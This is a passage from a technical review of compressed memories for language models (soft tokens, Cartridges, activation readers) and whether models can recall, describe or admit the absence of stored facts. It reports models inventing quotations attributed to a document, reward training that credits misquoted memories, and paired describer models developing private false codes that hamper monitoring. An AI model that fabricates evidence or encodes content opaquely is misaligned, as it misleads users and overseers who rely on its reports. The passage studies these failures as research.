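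The reader might also have learned to get higher scores from the judge without answering more accurately. For the 32B model, the judge that gave the rewards in training also scored the test. Ting and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rescore the answers, and the score on familiar questions still rose, from 82.8% to 88.7%.

It is less clear whether the reader learned to use compressed vectors specifically. In *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026) applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a model with the full text, and its average score rose from 70.5% to 76.8%. Some of the improvement that Ting and colleagues found may therefore be a general improvement in answering questions. Guo and colleagues' compression system, which also compresses 16 tokens into each vector, improved from 67.9% to 72.5% with reinforcement learning. That is higher than the full-text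 model's score before reinforcement learning, but the gap between the two models at the same stage of training grew from 2.6 to 4.2 points.

This affects the claim that compression is nearly lossless, since Ting and colleagues compared their final reader with a full-text model that had not received the same training. It doesn't affect the conclusion that the vectors held the facts. Guo and colleagues also retrained Ting and colleagues' method on a different model, Mistral-7B, where it averaged 62.9%, against 70.5% with the full text. It came close to the full-text score on the three collections that Ting and colleagues had trained on, but on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it scored only 38.6%, against 57.4% with the text. Another system with the same compression ratio scored 54.8% on PopQA, so the ratio alone can't explain the loss.

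### Was it the same model that recited and failed?

Ting and colleagues measured recitation after pretraining, but the wrong answers about Ocnus and the Old Firm came from a later version of the model. Supervised tuning on question answering alone had by then changed both the writer and the reader. The tuned model may no longer have been able to recite a text almost perfectly, and nobody tested whether it could. The recitation test also used general web text, not the passages the questions were based on.

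The final reader's answers provide some of the missing evidence. Using the vectors from the supervised stage, the reader often reproduced long passages exactly. Much of the wording must therefore have survived supervised tuning, unless the reader had already memorized the passages. It may have memorized some of them, since several of the question sets use Wikipedia, which is usually in language models' training data. Giving the reader the vectors of a different text would have settled this.

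A recitation with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.98 could also contain the errors seen in the answers. A recitation that swapped the wins of Rangers and Celtic would still contain exactly the same words and get a perfect score. Some of the apparent gap between reciting and answering may come from scoring recitations by word overlap and answers by whether the facts are right.

### Why reciting is easier

When a reader recites a text, it can use the words it has just written to work out what comes next. When it answers a question, it lacks those cues and has to find the right passage, extract the fact and often combine it with another. Ting and colleagues argue that supervised tuning makes the reader do all of this at once, whereas recitation spreads the work over many tokens. Writing out a passage first turns part of the question into a short recitation. Once the reader has written "Alba Longa" as ordinary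 text, it can use the name to look for the city's location.

Longer answers alone are probably not enough. The supervised reader also reasoned in steps about Ocnus, but its first step was already wrong.

Training only for recitation may not teach a reader to do anything else with the vectors. *GMSA* (2025), an earlier system that also averages vectors, needs a separate stage after reconstruction training to teach the reader to use its soft tokens. Tarasov and colleagues found a more extreme case with vectors optimised to make a frozen model recite one text. When they placed such a vector in front of the original text, which the model could still see in full, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and the model failed almost completely when it had to generate its answers. Accuracy recovered when they blocked attention to the vector in the model's early layers, so the vector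 was interfering with the model. Unlike the vectors of Ting and colleagues, these were trained only for recitation, but they show that a model can recite a text perfectly from a vector that makes it worse at answering questions.

### How often the reader writes out a passage

To measure how often the reader reconstructs passages while answering, Ting and colleagues counted answers that contained at least 20 consecutive words from the source. The table gives the percentages for all questions and for those that require several facts.

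| Reader | 7B, all | 7B, several facts | 32B, all | 32B, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Vectors, after supervised tuning | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Vectors, after reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 61.8 |

At 32B, the share rose from 2.8% to 31.5%, although no training example had shown the reader how to quote. The quotations were selective, and only about 3% of the source's words appeared in the answers. The average answer grew from 135 to 190 tokens.

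These figures don't show that quoting caused the better scores, because Ting and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of answers with and without a quotation. The 7B results suggest that quoting was only part of the cause. If the questions requiring several facts are the 3,000 from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, we can calculate that the share of answers with a 20-word quotation rose only from about 1.2% to 2.0% on the other 5,000. Yet accuracy on those 5,000 rose by 8.7 points on average, more than the 6.3 points on the questions where quoting became common. At 32B, accuracy rose more on the questions requiring several facts, as we would expect if quoting improved accuracy.

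The 7B reader may have written out pieces too short to be counted. Lowering the threshold to eight words raised its rate on the simpler questions from about 20% to 28%, but that increase is too small to easily explain the higher accuracy.

### Teaching quotation by imitation

If quoting helps, training the reader on good examples might work as well as reinforcement learning. Ting and colleagues tried this with the 7B model. They had a 72-billion-parameter model answer the same 60,000 questions from the full text, quoting the relevant sentences as it reasoned. They kept the 50,300 examples with correct answers and trained the supervised model to imitate them.

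| Collection | Supervised tuning | Quoting by imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 64.9 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| SQuAD | 66.6 | 77.5 | 79.8 |
| BioASQ | 71.3 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| TriviaQA | 85.2 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| MS MARCO | 53.9 | 46.3 | 58.7 |

Imitation achieved only about a quarter of the gain overall, partly because scores fell on TriviaQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. It achieved more than four fifths of the gain on SQuAD and more than half on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Imitation therefore seems to help when the answer is a detail in a passage, but to lower scores on some other kinds of question.

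Ting and colleagues observed that the imitating reader could produce quotations with the right form but the wrong names or numbers, though they don't say how often. One likely reason is that the larger model could copy each name from the text, while the reader has only the vectors. Imitation trains the reader to supply a name even when the vectors leave it uncertain. Reinforcement learning instead uses the reader's own attempts, and makes an attempt less probable when a misquoted name leads to a wrong answer.

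### A written-out passage can be false

Quoting first should make a report on a past session more accurate, but the quotation itself can be wrong. *When Less is More* tested whether relations between people and things survive compression, using questions that would expose errors such as "the nurse called the doctor" in place of "the doctor called the nurse". At 16 tokens per vector, 60% of the answers were correct with the 90-billion-parameter writer, against 83% with the 3-billion-parameter one, although the larger writer had the higher BLEU score. If a quotation reverses the roles, even careful reasoning from it will give the wrong answer. Models that read Cartridges have also made up quotations.

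Ting and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with their reader. Their count includes only passages that match the source exactly, so a quotation with one wrong digit may go uncounted. The judge doesn't catch the error either, because it is given the question, the reference answer and the reader's answer, but not the source.

Training can also reward a reply that misquotes the memory. Suppose a user asks whether she gave the assistant her door code, and the reader replies, "Yes, you wrote, 'My front door code is 4872.'" The code was 4827, but "yes" is the right answer, so the reply would probably earn the full reward. This kind of reinforcement learning corrects a quotation only when the final answer depends on it. The user has no copy of the session and would probably trust the wrong code more because it is in quotation marks.

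## Can a model say in words what a learned vector means?

When Ting and colleagues' reader writes out a passage before answering, it can use the question to decide what to look for, but it has no such guide when asked to describe the memory. Most research on such descriptions uses soft prompts, which are soft tokens that researchers optimise until a frozen model performs a task or follows an instruction. Soft prompts aren't compressed texts, but they enter the model in the same way as many compressed memories, so researchers can use them to test whether a model can explain a vector that it can use.

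### The nearest words

A soft token is in the same vector space as ordinary words, so we could try to read it by looking up the closest word. Maher (2026), in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, did this for a soft prompt that makes Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answer concisely. The closest matches were "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became".

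Each had a cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Chance alone would produce a match about this good. Gemma's word vectors have 2,560 numbers each, and its vocabulary has about 262,000 entries. If the word vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for an arbitrary vector would have a similarity of roughly

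$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 262{,}000}{2{,}560}} \approx 0.10.$$

Real word vectors aren't random, but "London" is hardly closer to this soft prompt than a typical word would be to nothing in particular.

Training doesn't require a soft token to end up near a suitable word, because the loss depends only on the model's output. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) cites Khashabi and colleagues, who found soft prompts that performed well while their nearest words formed arbitrary text or even contradicted the task. So even a sensible nearest word wouldn't be good evidence of what a soft token means. Looking up nearest words also treats each soft token separately, although several may carry one meaning together.

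### Putting the description in the vector's place

Other methods produce fluent text, which may still have nothing to do with the vector. When researchers know what a vector is for, they can compare the text with a reference description. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, propose another test, plug-in evaluation. They replace the vector in the prompt with its description and measure whether the model behaves in the same way:

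$$\text{score} = \frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

Here $x$ is the measured behaviour with the description, $b$ is the model's default behaviour and $t$ is the behaviour in the vector's training examples. Suppose the vector is meant to produce one-sentence answers. Gemma's answers average 42.9 sentences by default and the training answers average 1.2, so a description that brings the average down to 15.8 scores 65%.

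An early system, Gist-COCO, shows why a good plug-in result doesn't always mean a good description (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Say More with Less*). It compresses a passage or an instruction into gist vectors. FlanT5's frozen decoder turns these into a short text, which a Llama model receives in place of the original prompt. On PopQA, Llama-7B answered 22.8% of questions correctly with no passages, 34.9% with the short text and 43.3% with the full passages, so the text preserved about 59% of the full passages' benefit. For instructions of a familiar kind, the same calculation on word-overlap scores gives only 21%.

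Gist-COCO's writer receives the user's question while it compresses, and the resulting text is often just an answer. Given a passage about an Indian film and a question about the film's director, it wrote the director's name. Given an instruction to sort sentences into topics and a sentence about a new iPhone, it wrote "technology". Such text helps the next model, but a reader can't tell from it what the instruction was. The method also can't describe a session compressed before anyone asked about it.

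### Reading the model's inner states

InSPEcT, the method of Ramati and colleagues, is a version of *Patchscopes* (2024), a general framework for copying internal vectors from one run of a model into another. In the first run, the model processes a soft prompt. The second run has a prompt that lists a few task descriptions, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and ends with a row of placeholder x's. InSPEcT replaces the vectors of the x's with those computed for the soft prompt in the first run. If the model processes the soft prompt as a kind of task description, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

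Ramati and colleagues tested whether Llama models could say in words what soft prompts meant, using soft prompts learned for classifying texts by sentiment, news topic or subjectivity. They scored each description by the share of the task's labels it mentioned and by its word overlap with reference descriptions (ROUGE-1). The best descriptions mentioned every label and reached an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. Scores were generally higher for soft prompts that were more accurate on their task, and longer soft prompts were easier to describe.

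A second experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions depend on the vectors. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. When such a word appeared in the description of a soft prompt, the model's predictions tended to favour that answer, but when the word was absent, they were unbiased on average. The model could have guessed the name of a common task, but it is much harder to guess which soft prompts have a bias.

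What a description leaves out is less informative. One sentiment dataset has five labels, from "terrible" to "great", but the descriptions of its soft prompts often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these soft prompts may not capture the full range. Yet with these soft prompts, the model labelled 43.1% of the "terrible" examples correctly, so a label's absence from the descriptions did not mean that the soft prompts lacked it.

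InSPEcT also depends heavily on which layer the vectors come from and which layer they go into. A 32-layer model has 1,024 such pairs. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most pairs gave nonsense, and they chose the best one by comparing the pairs' outputs with known descriptions. A pair chosen this way may not work for a memory whose contents are unknown.

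### A separately trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts made for the original model. They first produced thousands of soft prompts of 20 soft tokens each for known tasks, then trained the copy to output a task's description when given its soft prompt. They trained one translator on classification tasks with five related labels each, and another on 539 more varied tasks.

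On new classification tasks, the first translator named 80% of the correct labels, while InSPEcT named none. But the translator also added incorrect labels. For a task with the labels drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it listed all five and then harp, cello and banjo. Its average F1 score, which penalises such additions, was 0.68. With a recall of 0.80, this suggests roughly two in five of the listed labels were wrong.

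When the researchers used the second translator's descriptions as prompts, the model's outputs had an average overlap of 0.22 with the correct outputs, compared with 0.70 for the soft prompts themselves. The descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, while InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%. These figures understate the translator's quality, because human-written task instructions did only slightly better. On the training tasks, those instructions scored about 0.2. Much of the loss must come from replacing a trained vector with any text. A soft prompt can learn from hundreds of examples what the answers should look like, while the written instructions mostly say what the task is. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task but not how to solve it.

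The translator's errors can be hard to spot. It described the soft prompt for the five sentiment labels as an instruction to sort sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", which is fluent and specific but entirely wrong. Because the translator has learned to output a task description for every input, a user couldn't recognize such an error from the style of the description.

A correct translation, like a successful probe, shows that the vectors contain the information and that a trained network can extract it. But the translator has different weights from the model that uses the soft prompt, so the translation is not a report by that model, which might still be unable to state the information.

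### Asking the model itself

Self-verbalisation means asking a model to say in words what a learned vector in its own input means, which may or may not count as introspection. Hewitt and colleagues test it with neologism learning, which adds a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trains only that word's vector. Each training example pairs a question, followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", with a response that has some property, such as flattery. The examples include no explanation of the word. After training, they ask the model for synonyms or a longer description of the word's meaning.

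The next table shows plug-in scores as percentages. The first column of scores is for the trained word itself.

| Property of the responses | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average of all seven properties | 92 | 83 | 25 |

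On average, the long descriptions work nearly as well as the trained words, but they aren't purely Gemma's own reports. Gemma answered twelve open-ended questions about each new word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini also received Gemma's answers to almost the same questions without the new word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have detected how often "like" occurred in the answers about the word that increases its use. If so, Gemini inferred that word's meaning from Gemma's behaviour, without Gemma ever stating it. The synonyms come directly from Gemma, but they score much lower.

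The 127% result for wrong answers shows a weakness of the plug-in test. The condensed description is an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. The training responses came from a strong language model told to answer incorrectly, so they were probably ordinary sentences with false content. But the judge rated only how wrong the answers were, and a random string counts as very wrong. A description can therefore score high by causing the measured effect, even if it misdescribes everything else about the responses.

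Some descriptions have the right effect on a model but would not tell a person what the vector does. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the one-sentence word, it gave "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and its responses shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" does fairly well on the plug-in test, but a person reading it would not learn that the vector makes answers short.

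Hewitt writes in a later summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that it is still unknown when models can describe what they learned. Maher's experiments suggest that this depends partly on where the vector appears in the sentence.

### "Be concise" in four soft tokens

Maher gave one copy of Gemma 3 4B the written instruction "Be concise" and another copy four soft tokens. Maher then trained the soft tokens to bring the second copy's next-token probabilities closer to the first copy's, using the same kind of imitation that produces a Cartridge. At first, the soft tokens were directly before the user's message. There, they closed 97% of the gap between the model without the instruction and the model with it.

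Maher then asked the model what the instruction at the start of the message meant. The best answer, "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way", had the right idea but added a task nobody had set. Another answer was just "Rewrite."

A second soft prompt made the model reply in Spanish. When Maher asked the model to describe it, every answer was in Spanish, and several began with "La instrucción al principio de tu mensaje" ("the instruction at the start of your message"). The model was following the instruction instead of stating it. The soft prompt affects every word the model produces, including the words of the description. A compressed session that contains the user's preference for Spanish could cause the same problem.

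Maher next repeated the training with the soft tokens inside a short sentence, such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." or "You should ___." The sentence changed from step to step, so the soft tokens had to work in every version. The soft tokens trained for conciseness now closed 99% of the gap, hardly more than before, but the model's descriptions of them improved greatly and included "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." The model described the Spanish soft prompt in English as "Please respond in Spanish."

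The sentence frame "Be ___" can't have revealed the answers by itself. It suggests that an instruction follows, but not which one, and the model gave a different correct answer for each soft prompt. A vector's usefulness is also a poor guide to whether the model can describe it, since soft prompts that scored 97% and 99% led to such different descriptions.

### Comparing the inner features

Maher used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. These networks learn to rebuild a model's inner vectors from a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If an autoencoder rebuilds a vector badly, that vector is probably unlike those the model computes for ordinary text.

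In layer 17, near the middle of Gemma, the error for the unframed "concise" soft prompt was about 50 times the error for random tokens. The error for the framed one was close to that for random tokens. The written instruction activated 532 features. The unframed soft prompt shared 5 of them, mostly ones that respond to anomalies and noise, while the framed one shared 36, including features for brevity and summaries. Maher concludes that a model can describe a soft prompt when it processes the prompt like ordinary text.

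This explanation fits the conciseness soft prompt better than the Spanish one. The unframed Spanish soft prompt was much closer to ordinary text, and its errors were nearer to those of the framed version at every layer, yet the model still failed to describe it in English. The written Spanish instruction activated 210 features, of which the unframed soft prompt shared 10 and the framed one 27. The framed "concise" soft prompt also shared only about 7% of its written instruction's features, so the model can describe a soft prompt correctly without processing it in nearly the same way as the written instruction.

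### A target with no obvious wording

Maher's third target was a behaviour that no written instruction had produced. Adding a fixed vector to Gemma's inner states changed its usual helpful style to dark, literary narration, and Maher then trained new soft prompts to imitate this style. In this case the framed soft prompt was easier to describe but imitated the style less accurately, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76% for the unframed one.

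Some descriptions of the framed soft prompt were reasonable, such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." Others were instructions to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos" or to resemble "a Bijagalese windjammer", neither of which exists. Maher interprets the names as a sign that the soft prompt encodes the idea of a character, and a feature that responds to proper nouns became more prominent with the frame. But the frame also leaves a gap that the model has to fill, and a model without a suitable word may make one up. If a session memory stored the name of a user's dog too imprecisely to recover, the same tendency could lead the model to give her a plausible but wrong name.

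These results come from a personal project page and cover three targets and one small model. Maher doesn't report plug-in scores for the descriptions. Maher suggests that framing explains the success of neologism learning, because the new words always appear inside a sentence. That is plausible, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't compare framed and unframed words.

### Choosing among several answers

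Another experiment is consistent with the idea that position matters. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover a hidden instruction from seemingly unrelated data. For example, they told a model to love cats in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then replaced the system prompt with 128 soft tokens, trained these to make the same model predict those numbers, and asked the model to repeat its system prompt. The soft tokens were therefore in a position whose role the model had already learned, and the question referred to that position.

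Even so, the model often answered with a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant". Hu and colleagues therefore built each description one sentence at a time from many candidates. At every step, they kept the four drafts that best predicted the number data when used as the system prompt. The final description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. With that description as the system prompt, the model gave the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and 4% with an empty prompt. An earlier method, which asks the model for a description without this search, named the right animal in 7 of 20 runs.

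This search needs the training data, which a system may have deleted after compressing a session. In principle, the system could instead compare the model's answers when given each description with its answers when given the vectors, which it still has. That would help reject made-up descriptions, but not wrong facts that the reader recovers from both.

A description can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the vector. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains up to three soft tokens per subject area to help a model find objects in specialised images. To put the tokens into words, the researchers had the model describe the objects in the training images with the soft tokens present, then condensed the descriptions into one instruction. This instruction performed as well as the best dedicated search for prompts. But the model could also see the images, so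 some of the useful content may have come from them. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure without the soft tokens and credited the tokens only with the difference between the two scores.

### Models trained to read activations

If a model can't describe its own vectors, another model might learn to do so. LatentQA, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), runs a model on a prompt that gives it some attribute, such as a persona, and stores its activations, the vectors computed inside it. It pairs these activations with questions and answers about the attribute, and a second model learns to answer the questions from the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this method to more varied training data and less familiar tests. In one example, a model has learned to hint at a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the second model names the word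 from the first model's activations.

These answers come from a second model's reading of the first, and they can differ from what the first model would report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds tests around this difference. In one, the researchers test whether activation descriptions reveal an essay writer's native language. As a check, they also ask the first model directly, in 32 different wordings.

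*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that activation readers can invent content or answer vaguely. It also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. This makes it harder to claim that an oracle reveals a model's hidden thoughts, as does the finding by Li and colleagues that a copy given only the original text could do equally well. With a compressed memory, however, the user would want the oracle to reconstruct the lost text and answer from it.

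Natural language autoencoders train two models together: one describes an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. The rebuilding works like a plug-in test and has a similar weakness, because a description can work well for the second model while telling a person little that is true. In a synthetic test with known facts, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently developed private codes, meaning false statements that the second model relied on to rebuild the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did.

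No study seems to have applied LatentQA or an activation oracle to gist tokens or to soft tokens that store a text. The closest case is *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), which stores documents as small changes to a model's weights. The researchers wanted to compare this with LatentQA but couldn't reproduce LatentQA from its published code, so they averaged a model's activations over each document and inserted the result into a new prompt, without training a model to interpret it. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began a scientific abstract, the continuation carried some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

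An existing activation reader might not work on compressed memories, because it was trained on activations from ordinary text, and learned vectors can be very different from those. Training a new reader would be straightforward, since developers could compress many sessions and write a description of each. The reader of an in-context autoencoder already answers questions about vectors, and it could learn to describe sessions from the same kind of examples.

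### From instructions to facts

The main limit of this evidence is that nearly all the vectors hold an instruction or a task, while a session consists largely of facts. "Be concise" fully describes one of Maher's soft prompts, but a description of a session would have to cover many unrelated items, and getting one right doesn't help with the next. In the invented session with a dog called Biscuit and the door code 4827, only the preference for Spanish replies resembles what these soft prompts hold.

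The label lists of Kongsomjit and colleagues come closest to a set of facts, but their errors would matter more in a session report. A list of instruments that includes a harp by mistake still gives a good idea of the task. A session report with the same error rate would include the user's dog but might add a cat and a parrot she doesn't have. The labels in each task were also closely related, so the translator could guess some of them from the others. It could not do this with unrelated facts, such as a user's having a dog and the code to her door.

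Plug-in scoring would also have to change. A few dozen ordinary questions are enough to check whether a description makes answers shorter, but they might not cover a fact such as the door code. A description that omits the code would then score as well as one that includes it. So the questions would have to cover every fact in the original session, and some should be about things the user never mentioned, to catch additions like the cat.

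## Does a model notice when its memory does not hold the answer?

When a model invents a name for a user's cat, the user may never have mentioned a cat, or compression may have lost the name she gave. "I don't have that" would be an acceptable reply in both cases, but it is harder for the model to recognise that the name is missing when compression lost it.

### Facts never stored and facts lost

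Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate these two sources of error mathematically. They consider $N$ possible questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers. A system learns the answers to $M$ of them, compresses what it learned into $B$ bits and then has to answer every question. If $f = M/N$ is the share of questions it has learned and $r = B/M$ is the number of bits per learned fact, its error rate can't be lower than

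$$f\,\delta^{\star}(r) + (1-f)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The right-hand term covers facts the system never learned, where a guess is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. The other term covers facts it learned but stored too coarsely, and $\delta^{\star}(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate when each fact gets $r$ bits.

With ten possible answers, storing one fact perfectly takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. If the system spreads those bits evenly over 500 facts, it will get at least 65% of them wrong. It could instead keep 48 facts perfectly, drop the others and decline every question about them. But then it needs a record of which 48 it kept, and the bound does not count the bits this record takes. Wang and colleagues calculate that recording which $M$ of $N$ possible questions the system can answer takes $\log_2 \binom{N}{M}$ bits. For 48 facts out of 5,000 possible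 questions, that is about 387 bits, more than twice what the answers take. A rough list that sometimes includes a fact the memory doesn't hold would take fewer bits. Even so, any such record takes up space, and training that rewards only correct answers does little to encourage keeping one.

Wang and colleagues also taught invented facts to language models by training adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. One 32-billion-parameter model got 3.5% of the facts wrong when taught 512, 33% when taught 8,192 and 85% when taught 28,672. For facts it had never been taught, the error rate was about 90%, which is chance level. So once a memory is badly overloaded, we can't tell from wrong answers whether a fact was lost or was never there. These facts were stored in weights, not in soft tokens or cache entries. The model also had to name a digit each time, so the experiment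 doesn't show whether it could have declined to answer.

### How a Cartridge learns its document

The best evidence on facts that were never stored comes from Cartridges, compact key-value caches that Eyuboglu and colleagues train separately for each document. One future use the researchers suggest is long-term memory in chatbots. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that a Cartridge is usually 10 to 100 times shorter than the text it replaces.

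Training starts with what Eyuboglu and colleagues call self-study. The model reads a chunk of the document, writes a question about it and answers the question. It repeats this many times with different kinds of prompt, including requests for summaries or creative uses of the text. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) followed this recipe in *Cartridges++* and generated about 131,000 question-and-answer pairs for a set of patient records about 114,000 tokens long. They initialized each Cartridge from the ordinary cache entries for the opening of the document.

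The loss is the imitation loss from earlier, except that the teacher has only the chunk $\tilde{x}$ in view instead of the whole text. The student is the same frozen model with only the Cartridge $C$, and training adjusts the numbers in $C$ to reduce the divergence at every position $t$ of every self-study conversation $s$:

$$\min_{C} \sum_{(s,\tilde{x})} \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, s_{<t})\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid C, s_{<t})\big)$$

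Every conversation in this sum comes from the document, so the student trains on tens of thousands of questions that the document can answer and hardly any that it can't. The loss doesn't penalise a Cartridge for making the model treat every question as one about the document.

Adding unanswerable questions could introduce errors, because the teacher sees only one chunk of the document at a time. If a question concerned another part of the document, the teacher might reply that the text doesn't mention it, and the student would learn to say that a fact is missing when its Cartridge should hold it. The teacher would need to see the whole document when answering questions about missing facts.

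Laguna and colleagues describe the gap in the loss as a missing requirement. When a question $q$ has nothing to do with the document, a model with the Cartridge loaded should behave as it would without any document, so the average of

$$D\big(p(y \mid q)\;\|\;p(y \mid C, q)\big)$$

over unrelated questions should be small, where $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. They found that Cartridges disturbed the model more than the full document did. With an irrelevant Cartridge loaded, the model did worse on general-knowledge questions and followed instructions less reliably. Longer training didn't repair this.

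### Questions about a different document

Laguna and colleagues tested whether the model notices missing evidence by loading the memory of one document and asking 50 questions about other documents from the same field. They did this for LongHealth, using the records of ten fictional patients, and for QASPER, using 16 papers on language processing. The set-up resembles the swapped-memory control for guessing, but here the researchers counted abstentions. The prompt did not mention that the model could decline to answer. A second language model judged each response and counted an abstention only if the first model stated that the source lacked the information and then gave no answer.

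With a Cartridge loaded, the model abstained on at most 10% of the questions. It abstained on 36% to 98% when it had the full text of the wrong document, no document, or a cache after either of two methods had discarded most of its entries. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 21% for the 10% rate and about 24% to 50% for the 36% rate, so even the smallest difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

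Without a document, the model often said that it lacked the information, so it already tended to decline, and loading the Cartridge suppressed that tendency. The Cartridge did not make up for this with better guesses. Laguna and colleagues compared Cartridges with H2O, which keeps the cache entries that received the most attention. At settings where both gave about the same share of correct answers, the model still abstained far less often with the Cartridge.

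A model that declined every question would score 100% on this test, so high scores alone aren't evidence of good judgement. Laguna and colleagues do not report how often each method declined questions about the right document. At strong compression, the discarding methods lose more of the document than Cartridges do, so some of their refusals might reflect a general lack of information. A refusal rate of at most 10% is still poor, since the loaded memory supported none of the answers.

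A personal session would probably be a harder test than patient records, because a memory about the user's dog is closer to a question about her cat than one patient's records are to a question about another patient. If she asks for her cat's name, the model may find "pet" and "name" in the memory and answer "Biscuit", which is the dog's name.

### Invented quotations

The model with a Cartridge also cited evidence that didn't exist. In a separate test, Laguna and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions on general knowledge while an unrelated Cartridge was loaded. One asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. With the Cartridge of patient records, the model claimed that the text introduced a patient with pancreatic cancer, then stated, "The Dalai Lama was born in 1955," and chose that year. The correct year is 1935. Another question asked how the current in a wire compares with the current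 in an LED lamp. The model cited a medical record in which "the current in the hands is warm and rosacea-like", and again answered incorrectly.

The model also invented a quotation to support a correct answer. When asked what causes the attraction between paired electrons in a superconductor, it correctly chose interactions with the ionic lattice. It supported this with a sentence it attributed to "the provided text", but that text was the collection of papers on language processing, which contains no such sentence. The statement is true and probably came from the model's training, but the model presented it as part of the document.

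Accuracy scores count that answer as a success, but it would mislead a user who relies on the model to report what she told it in her sessions. If she never said where she lives and the model inferred her city from other clues, "you told me you live in Lisbon" would be false even if she does live there.

Errors of this kind could also escape automatic checks. When told to write a biography of "John Doe" without commas, the model with the Cartridge of patient records wrote that he had pancreatic cancer and underwent a course of chemotherapy. The response passed because the check tested only the formatting and the first words.

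### Unrelated questions and a router

Laguna and colleagues tried two main remedies. One mixes general-purpose requests into the training, with the frozen model as the teacher and no document in its context, so the Cartridge learns not to change the model's answers to such requests. When these requests supplied only 1% of the answer tokens in training, general knowledge and instruction-following improved substantially, and the model less often treated the document as the source of its answers. They settled on 5%, which made answers to questions about the document little or no worse. Much larger shares did make those answers worse.

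The other remedy leaves the Cartridge unchanged and adds a router, which decides for each question whether to load it. The router stores vectors for about 1,700 of the self-study questions and averages the cosine similarities of the ten most similar to the new question. If the average is below a threshold, the model answers without the Cartridge. Laguna and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 5% of a held-out set of general requests would load the Cartridge. In tests on three long documents, the router accepted over 90% of relevant questions and rejected over 90% of unrelated ones, and general performance came close to that of a model with no document.

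A plain instruction to use the document only when relevant worked less well. It reduced the model's reliance on the document in some settings but did not restore its normal behaviour.

Laguna and colleagues report no abstention test for either remedy, and I doubt that success on general requests would carry over to abstention. A general request usually has an answer, so imitating the model on such requests trains the Cartridge not to interfere, but doesn't train the model to say that a document lacks something. The router has a related weakness. It would probably load the Cartridge for a question about a patient who isn't in the records, because the question looks much like the self-study questions about patients who are. For the same reason, it would probably load the memory of a session about a dog in response to "What is my cat's name?"

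Even a perfect router wouldn't show that the model can detect what its memory holds. The router bases its decision on stored questions, before the model has any access to the Cartridge. Like the probes that detect overflow, it is an external check. It may still help the user, but it can only indicate whether her question resembles the topics of the session, not whether a particular detail survived.

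### When compression removes the evidence

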